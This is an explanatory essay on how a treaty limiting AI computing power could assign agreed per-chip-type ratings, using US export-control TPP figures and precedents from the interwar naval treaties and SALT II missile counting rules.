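# Agreed per-type ratings for AI chips, modelled on arms-control counting rules

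## What a per-type rating is and why AI chips might need one

A per-type rating is a fixed number that the parties to a treaty agree to assign to every item of one type, whatever an individual item can do. The best-known example is the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a warhead number for each type of missile. They multiplied that number by the number of missiles of that type, regardless of how many warheads each missile actually carried.

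A treaty that limits computing power for AI could use the same approach. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) argues that such a treaty is practical to verify because training the most capable models takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips. But chips from rival countries, such as Nvidia's H100 and Huawei's Ascend 910C, differ in design and speed. A cap on computing power therefore means little until the parties agree on a counting rule, a treaty provision that sets how much each type of chip adds to the total. The draft AI agreements published so far add up chips by their rated speed, but none seems to specify how two rival states would agree on the rating for each type.

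### Speed, number formats and "dense" figures

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the matrix arithmetic used to train and run AI models. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and most of the work is multiplying one grid by another, which involves multiplying pairs of numbers and adding the results to running totals, billions of times. One multiplication or addition on numbers with a fractional part is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Chip makers state speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), usually in trillions (TFLOP/s). FLOP measures the amount of work done and FLOP/s measures how fast it is done, just as miles measure distance and miles per hour measure speed.

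The speed on a chip's datasheet is a peak. The chip would reach it only if every arithmetic unit were always busy and never waited for data, which does not happen in real work.

Peak speed also depends on how many bits (0s and 1s) the chip uses to store each number, commonly 32, 16 or 8. The research group Epoch AI explains that formats with more bits are more precise but need more storage and computation, and that AI developers have been moving to shorter ones. An H100 therefore has several peak speeds. Nvidia's specification table lists 67 TFLOP/s for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, 1,979 for 16-bit matrix arithmetic and 3,958 for 8-bit.

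The asterisk on both matrix figures marks them as "sparse", meaning they assume that many of the numbers in the grid are zeros, which the chip can skip. A "dense" figure assumes that the chip has to do every multiplication. *H100*, a page from the university computing service Tübingen ML Cloud, states that the values without sparsity are half those shown, which makes the H100's dense speed about 989 TFLOP/s at 16 bits and 1,979 at 8 bits. Qualcomm's *Dense TOPS vs. sparse TOPS* (2025) warns that sparse methods tend to make a model less accurate and take extra effort in training. Qualcomm sells chips, so it has a commercial interest in how they are compared, but US regulators also use dense values.

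Sparse and dense figures are easy to confuse. Epoch AI's page on hardware trends describes the H100 as 59 times faster in an 8-bit format than in 32-bit. That ratio requires dividing the sparse 8-bit figure, 3,958, by the 32-bit figure, 67. Using the dense 8-bit figure gives a ratio of about 30.

### Total processing performance

The US government has a formula that deals with most of this. Total processing performance (TPP) is the measure in American export controls on chips, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) defines it as

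TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation,

added up over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions. The 2 is there because datasheets count each such step as two operations, so "2 × MacTOPS" is normally just the speed on the datasheet. For the H100 at 16 bits:

989 × 16 = 15,824.

Multiplying by the bit length cancels the speed gained from using shorter numbers. The H100 runs twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, but its score is practically the same (1,979 × 8 = 15,832). Without the multiplication, the choice of format alone could double or halve a chip's score.

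The rule's technical notes also specify that the speed is the highest the manufacturer claims in its manual or brochure. If different formats give different TPPs, the highest one counts, so nobody can rate an H100 by its ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, which would give only 2,144 (67 × 32). TPP values are for dense matrices. TPP is therefore easy to calculate from the manufacturer's published figures.

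Relying on brochures may work better for export controls than for a treaty. A company that sells chips has a reason to advertise high speeds. Under a treaty cap, a government would want its own chips to have low ratings, and a national chip maker might help by publishing low figures or none.

There is also a case for writing down the number itself, not just the formula, because rounding can change the result. Half of Nvidia's 1,979 is 989.5, which gives a TPP of 15,832; Scher and colleagues use 989 and get 15,824. The gap is trivial for one chip, but over a million chips it comes to 8 million TPP, or about 500 H100s, and two governments that do not trust each other could argue over it for a long time.

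Using different formulas can create a bigger gap. Epoch AI also expresses computing capacity as a number of H100s, called H100-equivalents, but it compares chips by their maximum 8-bit speeds. The two methods agree for many chips, but they would disagree about a chip that reached 800 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and was no faster at 8. Its TPP would be 12,800, or 0.81 of an H100, while its 8-bit speed would make it worth 0.40. Both results are correct under their own formulas, so a country with chips like this would have a stake in which formula was used.

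Finally, the name "H100" covers several versions of the chip. Nvidia's table lists the SXM, discussed above, and the NVL, whose dense 16-bit speed gives a TPP of about 13,370. The Tübingen page lists a third, the PCIe, at about 12,100, nearly a quarter below the SXM. Epoch AI tells its contributors to record such versions under distinct names. The parties to a treaty would have to decide whether to count them as one type or three.

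### The ledger

Once each type has a rating, the rest is bookkeeping. A party's total is the sum, over all types, of the number held times the rating of the type:

total = (n₁ × r₁) + (n₂ × r₂) + … ,

where n is the number of chips of a type and r is that type's rating.

In this example, two invented chips, the Oak and the Fern, have ratings of 16,000 and 6,000 respectively. Two states have agreed that neither state may exceed 2 billion TPP.

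| | Oaks | Ferns | All chips | Total TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 100,000 | 50,000 | 150,000 | 1.90 billion |
| State B | 20,000 | 250,000 | 270,000 | 1.82 billion |

State B has far more chips but slightly less computing power. Dividing the totals by 15,824 gives about 120,000 H100-equivalents for State A and 115,000 for State B. State A has 100 million TPP to spare, enough for 6,250 more Oaks or about 16,700 more Ferns.

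Now suppose that State A's experts persuade everyone that the Fern should be rated 7,000. State A's total rises to 1.95 billion and stays within the limit. State B's rises to 2.07 billion, and it has to retire 10,000 Ferns even though it has bought no new chips. States would have reason to fight over the ratings, because a single rating largely determines the total of a state that holds mostly one type of chip.

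US law already uses sums of this kind. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, describes an export rule of November 2026 with a threshold of 12 million aggregate TPP, or about 758 H100s. Above that threshold, the rule requires a licence to supply chips to a data centre that serves companies based in China or certain other countries. The threshold applies to one data centre or to several linked ones. However, the US wrote the rule alone and did not need a rival to accept the arithmetic.

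### Counting every chip as one, or testing every chip

A treaty could do without ratings altogether. It could count every AI chip as one, or it could measure what each chip actually does.

Unit counting is the least demanding method, because inspectors only have to recognise and count AI chips, and owners don't have to disclose anything about performance. But the count can be a poor measure of computing power. The 2023 US rule covers some chips with a TPP as low as 1,600, about a tenth of an H100's. A state with a cap of 100,000 chips would replace its slowest chips with the fastest on the market, and its computing power could grow several times over without changing the count. This would matter much less if all chips were roughly alike or if the treaty banned new models.

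Testing every chip is, in principle, the most accurate method. It would detect faulty chips and chips that are faster than their makers admit. It is also the most intrusive, because someone has to run a program on each machine, or watch the owner run it, inside buildings where companies and governments do secret work. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. A ten-minute test on each would take more than three million hours of chip time, not counting travel.

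Test results could also be disputed. Nvidia lists the power draw of the H100 SXM as up to 700 watts and "configurable". A chip on less power will generally run slower under heavy load, so an owner who wanted a low score could lower the power before an inspection and raise it afterwards. The parties would have to agree on settings, software and a test program, so they would repeat at every site much the same argument they would have over ratings.

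The closest thing to measurement in current practice is a January 2026 US rule on chip sales to China. According to the law firm Finnegan, exporters who want a licence must certify, among other things, that independent US testing has verified the chips' performance. The testing happens before the sale, so nobody has to enter a rival's data centre.

A per-type rating sits in between. Inspectors need to tell models apart and count them, which is somewhat harder than plain counting but does not involve running anything. A state reveals design secrets only once per type, and only to the extent that the other side does not trust the datasheet. But the rating is approximate, since a worn-out Oak and a perfect one both count as 16,000.

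Random errors in tests of individual chips would tend to cancel out over a large stock, but an error in a type's rating does not, because it applies to every chip of that type. If the Fern's rating is 5 per cent too high, State B's total will include 75 million TPP that it does not have, and State A's only 15 million. Both sides can at least see the rating and know in advance how it will affect their totals.

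Ratings make inspections less intrusive, but how much that matters depends on the rest of the treaty. Koopmanschap and Barten follow Scher and colleagues in describing a strict regime, in which every chip sits in a monitored facility and inspectors at first have continuing physical access. For a state that had accepted those terms, a speed test would add little intrusion. Ratings make most sense in a looser agreement, where inspectors visit occasionally and states want to keep what their machines do secret.

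None of the three methods helps with chips that nobody has declared. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of those 20.2 million chips to an owning company. Of the rest, about 1.1 million went to China without a named owner, and about 3.4 million went to smaller firms and unknown owners. Even the sales figures are estimates, because companies do not disclose exact numbers for most chip types, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. A counting error as large as the untraced share would matter far more than whether a chip is rated 6,000 or 6,300.

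### What the older treaties fixed

Three arms-control precedents come up as models for rules of this kind, but only START fixed a number per type. The naval treaties that began at Washington in 1922 set a standard way to measure a warship's weight, and each ship then had its own figure. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) of 1990 listed which tanks, aircraft and other equipment counted, and each piece of listed equipment counted as one.

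For chips, the TPP formula alone resembles the naval approach, a list of covered models alone resembles the CFE approach, and a list with an agreed number for each model is the START approach. A workable AI treaty would probably borrow from all three, because it would need both a method for setting the numbers and a list of the chips that need them.

### What a rating leaves open

Deciding which chips to list is not simple. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips, and their draft also covers hardware that owners could repurpose for AI. Koopmanschap and Barten say that an agreement has to specify which chip types to track, and they limit their own analysis to AI accelerators, excluding consumer graphics chips and ordinary processors.

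A chip's performance also depends on its memory, because a fast chip that has to wait for data wastes part of its speed. Scher and colleagues judge that memory matters less overall than operations per second, so they measure in H100-equivalents, but their draft also limits the total memory of an unmonitored cluster. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that under the American rule of January 2026, a chip qualifies for the more lenient review only if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves in and out of memory, is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. A single rating would have to combine memory capacity and bandwidth with speed in one number or leave them to a separate limit.

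The largest omission from a rating is use, because it measures the speed of a stock of chips but does not cover what they compute or for how long. Scher and colleagues would let anyone run up to 16 H100s without monitoring, and would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. At peak speed, 16 H100s would need two years to do that much work. A thousand would need less than two weeks, but they could also spend that time recommending videos. The Bureau of Industry and Security's November 2026 export rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, distinguishes between uses, even though the chips and their TPP may be identical. Its licence requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies, because the agency does not see the same threat to national security in them.

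## Standard displacement in the naval treaties, 1922 to 1936

The earliest of these precedents came out of a naval race after the First World War. The United States, Britain and Japan were all planning or discussing larger battle fleets, and the war had left Britain nearly bankrupt. In November 1921 the American Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that the powers stop building battleships and scrap many they already had. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed a treaty the following February. Because it limited fleets by weight, the five governments first had to agree on how to measure a warship's weight.

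### Why the powers needed a common ton

Navies call a ship's weight its displacement because a floating ship displaces its own weight of water. That weight changes as the ship uses its supplies, and a cruiser can burn a couple of thousand tons of fuel on a long voyage. Each navy had its own convention for how much fuel, water and ammunition to include, so the same ship could have different displacements. During the conference the British wanted to measure their next battleships in their own "legend" tonnage, but a ship of 35,000 legend tons was about 37,000 tons by the American method.

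The delegates argued at least as hard over which ships to count. Hughes wanted a ratio of 10 to 6 between the American and Japanese fleets and justified it by their existing strength. By the US Navy's figures, Japan had 6.8 tons of battleships and battlecruisers in commission for every 10 American tons, or 8.4 if the oldest designs were left out. The Americans lowered the figure to 5.3 by counting their unfinished ships, each in proportion to how much of it they had built. The choice of which ships to count changed the ratio much more than any definition of a ton could. Japan demanded 7 and accepted 6 only after the United States and Britain agreed not to build new bases or fortifications in much of the western Pacific.

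### What the definition left out

The agreed measure was standard displacement. The treaty, printed in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), in Foreign Relations of the United States, defines it as the weight of a ship that is complete, fully manned and ready for sea, with all its guns, ammunition, stores, provisions and drinking water, but without fuel or reserve feed water. Feed water is the fresh water that a ship's boilers turn into steam. No working ship was ever in this condition, as the naval history blog Naval Gazing points out in *The Washington Naval Treaty* (2018).

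The more obvious solution was to weigh every ship with a fixed share of its fuel, ammunition and provisions on board. The American delegates objected because their ships had to cross the Pacific and so needed more fuel than, for example, Italian ships that stayed in the Mediterranean. Suppose a treaty caps cruisers at 10,000 tons with full tanks, and an American cruiser needs 2,500 tons of fuel and an Italian one 1,000 (these figures are invented). The American designer then has 7,500 tons left for hull, engines, armour and guns, while the Italian designer has 9,000. If the cap excludes fuel, both have 10,000 tons.

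The United States therefore gained most from the definition, and Britain, which had an empire to patrol, probably gained too. Italy lost an advantage it would have had if fuel had counted, and Japan may have lost a little, since it planned to fight near home. Long-range ships kept some of their handicap, because larger fuel tanks need a larger hull and the hull still counted. According to Naval Gazing, the American ship would still have been weaker, though by much less. Reserve feed water was presumably excluded for the same reason as fuel, since a ship needs more of it on a longer voyage.

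A state whose AI chips had unusually large memories might have an equally respectable technical argument for leaving memory out of the rating.

### Old ships and new ships

The new definition did not apply to ships already completed. They kept the tonnage that their own navies had given them, except that France and Italy had to convert metric tons into the treaty's ton of 2,240 pounds. The treaty listed 70 ships that the five powers could keep, nearly all with tonnages set this way. Sister ships mostly had the same figure. For example, five British battleships were listed at 25,750 tons each and four Japanese battlecruisers at 27,500. For the old fleets, the lists therefore came close to a set of per-type ratings supplied by each owner.

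This avoided a long argument about re-weighing old ships, but it meant that comparisons mixed two measures of tonnage. In March 1929 a British member of parliament, Sir Cyril Cobb, asked whether the Admiralty would restate the whole fleet in standard displacement. He assumed that this would considerably reduce the recorded tonnage of every nation's pre-war ships (Hansard, 1929). The government's spokesman did not dispute this. He replied that the Admiralty could apply the method to any ship, but that because of the treaty's wording the official Navy List gave standard displacement only for ships completed since the treaty. If Cobb was right, an old battleship was listed as heavier than a new one of the same actual weight.

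Ships completed later had to be rated in the standard condition. The treaty appointed nobody to weigh them, so each government calculated the figures for its own ships and sent them to the other governments.

The limits below are in tons of standard displacement. A capital ship was a warship, other than a carrier, that exceeded 10,000 tons or had guns larger than 8 inches.

| | United States | British Empire | Japan | France | Italy | Limit per ship |
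|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 | 175,000 | 175,000 | 35,000 |
| Aircraft carriers | 135,000 | 135,000 | 81,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 | 27,000 |
| Other warships | none | none | none | none | none | 10,000 |

The capital-ship totals limited replacement tonnage, so Britain could for the time being keep 558,950 tons, including the battlecruiser Hood at 41,200 tons. Each power could also build two carriers of up to 33,000 tons each within its carrier total.

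The limits per ship were as political as the totals. According to the naval history site Navy General Board, Hughes pressed for a 35,000-ton limit because the ships Britain had in mind would have upset the balance between the two fleets. The British delegate, Arthur Balfour, answered that Britain's older ships were inferior and that it needed the extra tonnage. The 10,000-ton limit came from an existing class of British cruisers and soon became the standard size for new cruisers.

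### The 3,000-ton allowance

Many of the retained ships dated from before the war, when designers gave little thought to aircraft or submarines. The treaty let each owner add up to 3,000 tons to an existing ship to protect it against air and submarine attack. The owner could use the weight for deck armour or for bulges, which are compartments along the hull that take the force of a torpedo. The owner could not change the side armour or main guns, with exceptions for France, Italy and one British ship. The clause did not require the owner to raise the ship's rating by the weight added. If the United States had used the full allowance on its 18 listed ships, it would have gained 54,000 tons, or a tenth of its national total.

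A thicker deck also keeps out shells that fall steeply at long range, so the restriction to air and submarine defence was weaker than it looked. Japan began rebuilding its four Kongo-class battlecruisers in 1924. According to Osprey Publishing's *The Reconstruction of the Battle Fleet of the Imperial Japanese Navy*, the ships lost speed but ended up with protection almost as good as a battleship's, and in 1931 Japan reclassified three of them as battleships.

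The United States also applied the clause to Lexington and Saratoga, two unfinished battlecruisers it was turning into aircraft carriers. It could not make the design fit into 33,000 tons, and *Washington Cherry Trees I./ Part 3* (Warship Projects, 2017) describes proposals that went as far as removing half the machinery. With the clause's extra 3,000 tons, the ships just fitted into 36,000. This was a stretch, because the clause dealt with the reconstruction of "retained" ships and these two had never been finished. For most of their careers the navy listed them at 33,000 tons with an asterisk. Together they used up 66,000 tons of the American carrier allowance but weighed about 72,000.

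A chip treaty could have the same problem with upgrades. If owners may add memory or better cooling to an old chip without having it re-rated, someone will eventually argue that a half-built product counts as an old chip.

### What changed in 1930 and 1936

The Washington treaty set no national totals for cruisers, destroyers or submarines. A conference in Geneva in 1927 failed to agree on any, and the London treaty of 1930 set them only for the United States, Britain and Japan, as France and Italy refused that part. The London treaty, reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, rated every combatant ship in the standard condition and did not repeat the exemption for completed ships. Submarines had a separate definition of that condition, which also excluded lubricating oil, fresh water and ballast.

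By then the powers no longer counted all cruiser tons equally, and set separate total tonnages for heavy cruisers, which had guns above 6.1 inches, and light cruisers, which did not. One article also set something like an exchange rate between the two. The United States could have 18 heavy cruisers of about 10,000 tons each, but in place of each of the last three it could choose 15,166 tons of light cruisers. A ton of heavy cruiser was thus worth about a ton and a half of light cruiser, presumably because counting weight alone would have undervalued the bigger guns. If TPP proved too crude for a chip treaty, negotiators could similarly set separate totals for different kinds of chip and a fixed rate for trading between them.

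The wording still needed clarifying, and within two months of signing, the United States exchanged notes with Japan and Britain to confirm that "category" in one article also meant "sub-category".

The London treaty also postponed new battleships until after 1936. According to Osprey Publishing, the delegates informally agreed that navies could rebuild old ones more thoroughly than the Washington rules envisaged. Japan promptly began doing so. Side agreements like this can change what a treaty limits without changing its text.

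At the next conference Japan demanded equality, did not get it and walked out. The treaty of March 1936 therefore had no national totals, but it kept the 1922 definition and used it to rate every ship. It limited each capital ship to 35,000 tons, each carrier to 23,000 and, in most cases, each new cruiser to 8,000. In *Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis* (1936), the chairman of the American delegation regretted that Japan and Italy had not signed and that the treaty did not reduce total tonnage. *Naval Treaty* (Auckland Star, 1938) reported that when Italy joined in December 1938, Britain told the Italians it did not intend to build battleships beyond 40,000 tons, so the original 35,000-ton limit no longer meant much.

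### Notification without inspection

Under the 1922 treaty, a government that replaced a capital ship or carrier had to tell the others when it laid the keel and when it completed the ship. Each time, it had to give the ship's standard displacement, length, width and draught (how deep it sits in the water). The 1930 treaty extended these requirements to most smaller warships and set a deadline of one month after each event.

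The 1936 treaty went much further. NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* lists the details that a government had to send at least four months before laying a keel, including designed speed, engine power, type of fuel and the number of guns. An important change to the design restarted the four-month wait. This gave rivals time to study a ship before construction began, which would also be useful for a new chip.

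None of the three treaties gave anyone the right to board a foreign warship and check its weight. The governments also did not agree on the quantities to be used in the definition. In January 1931 the Admiralty told another member of parliament, Commander Bellairs, that the Royal Navy allowed 320 pounds for each man and his belongings, a usual number of rounds for each gun, and provisions for a period that varied by type of ship. It said it did not know what other navies allowed for any of these, but had no reason to think that they left out any of their war equipment (Hansard, 1931).

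The weight allowed for each crew member had little effect on a ship's standard displacement. Military Wiki's *Italian cruiser Gorizia* lists a crew of 841, which comes to 120 tons at 320 pounds a head and 75 tons at 200 pounds. The difference is less than half a per cent of a 10,000-ton cruiser. But navies had similar discretion over food, water and ammunition. In the comments below Naval Gazing's article, a reader recalls that the United States reclassified half of the ammunition storage in one class of cruisers as "emergency reserves". The blogger adds that navies could keep the liquid-filled layers of a ship's torpedo protection dry most of the time and so avoid counting the liquid. These are anecdotes, but they show how a navy could lower a ship's declared displacement without openly breaking the definition.

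### Cheating and weight growth

Some ships were too heavy for bookkeeping to explain. Military Wiki lists Gorizia's standard displacement as 11,683 tons, about 17 per cent above the 10,000 tons that Italy could declare for a cruiser without admitting a breach. Naval Gazing's *Interwar Naval Diplomacy* (2019) says Italy, Japan and Germany all cheated extensively. Its typical case is a "10,000 ton ship" built on about 12,000 tons, which is close to Gorizia's figure.

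Naval Gazing considers Japan's Mogami-class cruisers probably the worst violators, but gives neither a declared nor an actual tonnage for them. According to a reader's comment, Japan gave these ships the 6-inch guns of a light cruiser but made the turret rings the same size as those for 8-inch guns. If so, their classification as light cruisers was also doubtful.

A ship could exceed its declared displacement without any cheating. Designers had to estimate the weight of thousands of parts before anyone built them, and navies tended to add equipment along the way. The American battleship North Carolina, laid down in 1937 under the 35,000-ton limit, had a standard displacement of about 36,600 tons, nearly 5 per cent over. It was completed in 1941, and Naval Gazing notes that practically all the battleships designed to the treaty limits came out overweight because the treaties had lapsed by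 the time they entered service. Designers could also overestimate. Britain's Nelson, built in the 1920s under the same limit, came out at about 33,300 tons. An overweight ship was evidence of cheating only if the government knew the real weight when it declared the lower one, and a foreign navy could rarely find that out.

The declared dimensions offered a partial check on displacement, because length and beam are hard to disguise in harbour and an overweight ship sits too deep. For a hull of Gorizia's size, an extra 1,683 tons would add roughly 60 centimetres to the draught. However, the ship weighed about 2,600 tons more at full load than in the standard condition, which increased its draught by nearly a metre. An observer on the quay would therefore have had to know how much fuel was on board to tell from the waterline whether the ship was overweight. Naval Gazing estimates that a navy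 could hide an excess of perhaps 30 per cent by reporting a false draught, but that larger excesses became increasingly obvious.

Naval Gazing makes the best case for the treaties, which is that facing a 12,000-ton cruiser that should have weighed 10,000 tons was better than facing a 20,000-ton cruiser with 10-inch guns. This argument seems right but incomplete. The definition of standard displacement gave designers a target and made clear what counted as cheating, but cheating was limited mostly because rivals could see the ships. The treaties also put honest governments at a disadvantage, since a navy that kept to 10,000 tons had to plan for opponents whose cruisers were up to a fifth heavier.

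A chip's appearance reveals less about its speed than a warship's appearance reveals about its tonnage. One chip can be several times faster than another of the same size, so a false rating could be much further from the truth than a false tonnage before anyone noticed. But a chip fits on a laboratory bench, so two rival states could test a sample together far more easily than two navies could have weighed a cruiser.

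## Counting missiles by what their type had been tested to do, SALT II, 1979 to 1986

The naval treaties dealt with ships that any visitor could see in harbour. By the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to limit the nuclear warheads on each other's missiles, which were much better hidden. Their second strategic arms limitation treaty, SALT II, classed every missile by what its type had done in flight tests. Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed it in Vienna in June 1979. The US Senate never ratified it, but both governments undertook to observe it, and one of its rules led to a long dispute over a Soviet missile called the SS-25.

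### Why the treaty limited launchers

A re-entry vehicle is the part of a missile that carries one warhead back through the atmosphere. Early missiles had only one. In 1968 the United States began testing missiles that carried several. A small final stage, or "bus", turned between releases to send each one towards a different target. *SALT Treaties*, an encyclopedia article, puts the American lead in this technology at five years. The first SALT agreements, in 1972, did not restrict it, so both sides could keep adding warheads without adding launchers.

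SALT II provided for no inspections, so each side had to rely on what the treaty called national technical means, chiefly satellites, radars and listening posts. Satellite photographs could show missile silos, which take a long time to build and don't move, and the number of launch tubes on a submarine in the shipyard. But they couldn't show how many warheads a missile in its silo carried, because the re-entry vehicles holding the warheads sit under a cover on the missile's nose, and the missile sits under the silo's lid.

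The negotiators therefore limited launchers. The *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, as reproduced by the American Presidency Project, allowed each side a combined total of 2,400 long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers, falling to 2,250 in 1981. No more than 1,320 of these could be launchers for multiple-warhead missiles or bombers with long-range cruise missiles. Of those 1,320, no more than 1,200 could be missile launchers, and no more than 820 could be missile launchers on land. To apply the last three limits, the two sides had to agree on which missiles had multiple warheads.

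### One test counted for the whole type

Once a country had flight-tested a missile type with two or more independently aimed re-entry vehicles, every missile of that type counted as a multiple-warhead missile, even if the country had also tested the type with a single warhead. The treaty named seven such types, three American and four Soviet.

The rule mattered more to the Soviet Union, which had tested all four of its types with both single and multiple warheads. Arkin, Burrows and colleagues note in *Nuclear weapons*, a chapter of the 1986 yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, that single-warhead versions of three of them might have been in service. Each of those missiles would have counted toward the 1,200 limit despite carrying only one warhead. In exchange, neither side had to look under a missile's nose cover to count its warheads.

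Similarly, once a launcher had contained or fired a multiple-warhead missile, all launchers of that type counted towards the lower limits, except those used only for testing and training.

The hardest case was a pair of missile fields in Soviet Ukraine, at Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, where the Soviet Union kept single-warhead and multiple-warhead missiles in silos that looked much alike from above. The treaty named the two places and counted every silo there as a launcher of multiple-warhead missiles, which prevented Moscow from arguing that the silos with single-warhead missiles were a separate type. If such a field had 100 silos and only 60 held multiple-warhead missiles (invented figures), all 100 would count toward the Soviet limit on multiple-warhead launchers.

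The parties agreed that any new or substantially rebuilt launcher had to show from the outside which kind of missile it was for. Construction programmes already under way were exempt.

The rules for bombers went further by assigning each type a number. For one of its limits, the treaty counted every bomber of a type as carrying as many long-range cruise missiles as the best-equipped bomber of that type. No bomber of an existing type could have more than 20, and the average across a country's cruise-missile bombers could not exceed 28. START later attributed warheads by type in a similar way.

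An aircraft could avoid being counted as its type only if visible differences showed that it could not do the same job. The Soviet Union promised to make such changes to 31 tankers built on the airframe of its Bison bomber. In 1985, according to Arkin and colleagues, Moscow reported converting another 15 Bisons to tankers, but Washington refused to accept this because nothing on the outside of the aircraft confirmed it. The owner of a slowed-down AI chip would have the same difficulty proving the change if the chip differed from the full-speed model only in a software setting.

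When SALT II was signed, the United States declared 1,046 launchers of multiple-warhead missiles (550 on land and 496 on submarines) and the Soviet Union declared 752 (608 on land and 144 on submarines). Both were below the limit of 1,200, so the type rules did not immediately force either side to dismantle anything. Parties can agree on a strict counting rule more easily when neither is close to the limit yet.

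### The freeze on re-entry vehicles

Counting launchers would have achieved little if each side could keep adding warheads to its missiles. The treaty therefore recorded the largest number of re-entry vehicles each missile type had carried in flight by 1 May 1979. Land-based missiles could not be tested or deployed with more than that number. The last column of the table gives the loads that Arkin and colleagues estimated for the start of 1986.

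| Missile type | Based on | Most re-entry vehicles tested | Estimated load, 1986 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minuteman III (US) | land | 7 | 3 |
| Poseidon C-3 (US) | submarines | 14 | 10 |
| Trident C-4 (US) | submarines | 7 | 8 |
| SS-17 (USSR) | land | 4 | 4 |
| SS-18 (USSR) | land | 10 | 10 |
| SS-19 (USSR) | land | 6 | 6 |
| SS-N-18 (USSR) | submarines | 7 | 1 to 7 |

The Trident's estimated load is higher than its tested number, but this did not breach SALT II, which set no separate ceiling for each type of submarine missile. All submarine missiles shared a ceiling of 14 warheads, the most that any of them had carried in a test.

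A missile type could be tested with many more re-entry vehicles than it carried when deployed. The United States had flown the Minuteman III with seven but had never deployed it with more than three. At three each, 550 missiles carried 1,650 warheads. At seven each, they would have carried 3,850, which the freeze alone would have permitted. The Soviet Union obtained a separate American statement, which became part of the agreed text, promising not to test or deploy the missile with more than three. The promise covered only this type, and satellites could not check the deployment part.

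A chip's peak speed is similar to the maximum number of warheads tested on a missile type. A state that usually ran its chips well below peak speed might ask for a lower rating, just as a Minuteman III carrying three warheads might seem to deserve a lower number than seven. The other side would want to know what prevented the state from running the chips faster.

The negotiators also tried to prevent a country from practising the release of extra re-entry vehicles. A bus could perform the manoeuvre for releasing an eleventh re-entry vehicle without carrying one, so the treaty limited the number of release manoeuvres as well. It also set minimum weights for re-entry vehicles, because a missile could have carried more of them if they were lighter.

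These precautions did not prevent suspicion. Arkin and colleagues describe three tests of the SS-18, in late 1978, early 1979 and 1983, in which the missile released ten re-entry vehicles and the bus then changed course again as if to release more. Some Americans alleged that the SS-18 could carry 14. An official of the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency replied in April 1985 that the Soviet Union had never tested it with more than ten and that loading more would be very risky. The first two tests took place before the cut-off date. The third would have broken the rule if the extra movements were practice releases, but the rule allowed manoeuvres to release decoys as long as they looked different from those used to release re-entry vehicles.

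### What made a missile new

A freeze by type invites an obvious evasion, which is to build a better missile and give it the old name. SALT II dealt with this by defining a new type. A land-based missile was new if it differed from every missile tested by 1 May 1979 in any of these respects:

- the number of stages
- the type of propellant, solid or liquid, in any stage
- the length, largest diameter, launch weight or throw-weight, by more than 5 per cent

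Throw-weight is roughly a missile's payload. The treaty defined it as the combined weight of the re-entry vehicles, the devices that aim and release them, and the penetration aids, such as decoys, that help them get past defences. With the 5 percent margin, a missile with a throw-weight of 1,000 kilograms (an invented figure) could go up to 1,050 in a modernised version. The margin also applied to reductions, except that a country could always fly a missile with fewer re-entry vehicles or decoys and correspondingly less fuel.

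Each side could test and deploy one new type, which had to be a "light" missile, no heavier than the Soviet SS-19. Its design could change during early testing. After the twenty-fifth launch, or the last launch before deployment if that came sooner, the 5 per cent margins applied to it too.

The Carter administration had wanted to ban all new missile types. According to the Washington Post's *Two Sticking Points of SALT* (1986), the Soviet Union refused, and the two sides agreed to allow one each, which left room for the American MX missile. Ralph Earle, who led the US delegation at the end of the talks, later called the restriction "only a gesture" compared with the limits on quality Washington had hoped for.

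A more practical weakness was that the parties did not write down the length, diameter or weight of any existing missile, although they recorded the re-entry vehicle numbers for each multiple-warhead type and exchanged figures for the number of launchers in ten categories. Each side therefore had to supply for itself the figure to which the 5 per cent applied, and the Soviet government did not disclose the specifications of its weapons.

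### The SS-25 and the SS-13

In October 1982 the Soviet Union began testing the SS-24, a medium-sized missile with ten warheads, and declared it as its one permitted new type. Early in 1983 it began testing the SS-25. A US government paper published by the State Department's Office of the Historian describes the SS-25 as small and solid-fuelled, with a single re-entry vehicle. The missile travelled on a truck, which made it hard for an enemy to find and destroy.

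Moscow said the SS-25 was a modernised SS-13, not a new missile. The SS-13 was a solid-fuelled, single-warhead missile from the 1960s, and Moscow had only about 60 of them. Washington said the SS-25 was a second new type and therefore forbidden.

The argument was about throw-weight. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency put the SS-25's throw-weight at 50 per cent more than the SS-13's, ten times the permitted margin. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the Soviet chief of staff, answered in June 1986 that the Americans had underestimated the old missile's throw-weight and overestimated the new one's. The Washington Post reported that he cited technicalities, which the United States rejected, but gave no Soviet figure for either missile.

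Akhromeyev's answer was more plausible than it may sound, because two moderate errors in opposite directions can produce a large difference. Suppose the Americans estimated the SS-13's throw-weight at 100 units and the SS-25's at 150. If the true figures were 118 and 123, each estimate was off by 18 per cent, and the SS-25 was only about 4 per cent above the SS-13. If only the SS-13 estimate was wrong, its true throw-weight would have had to be at least 143 to keep the difference within 5 per cent, which is much harder to believe.

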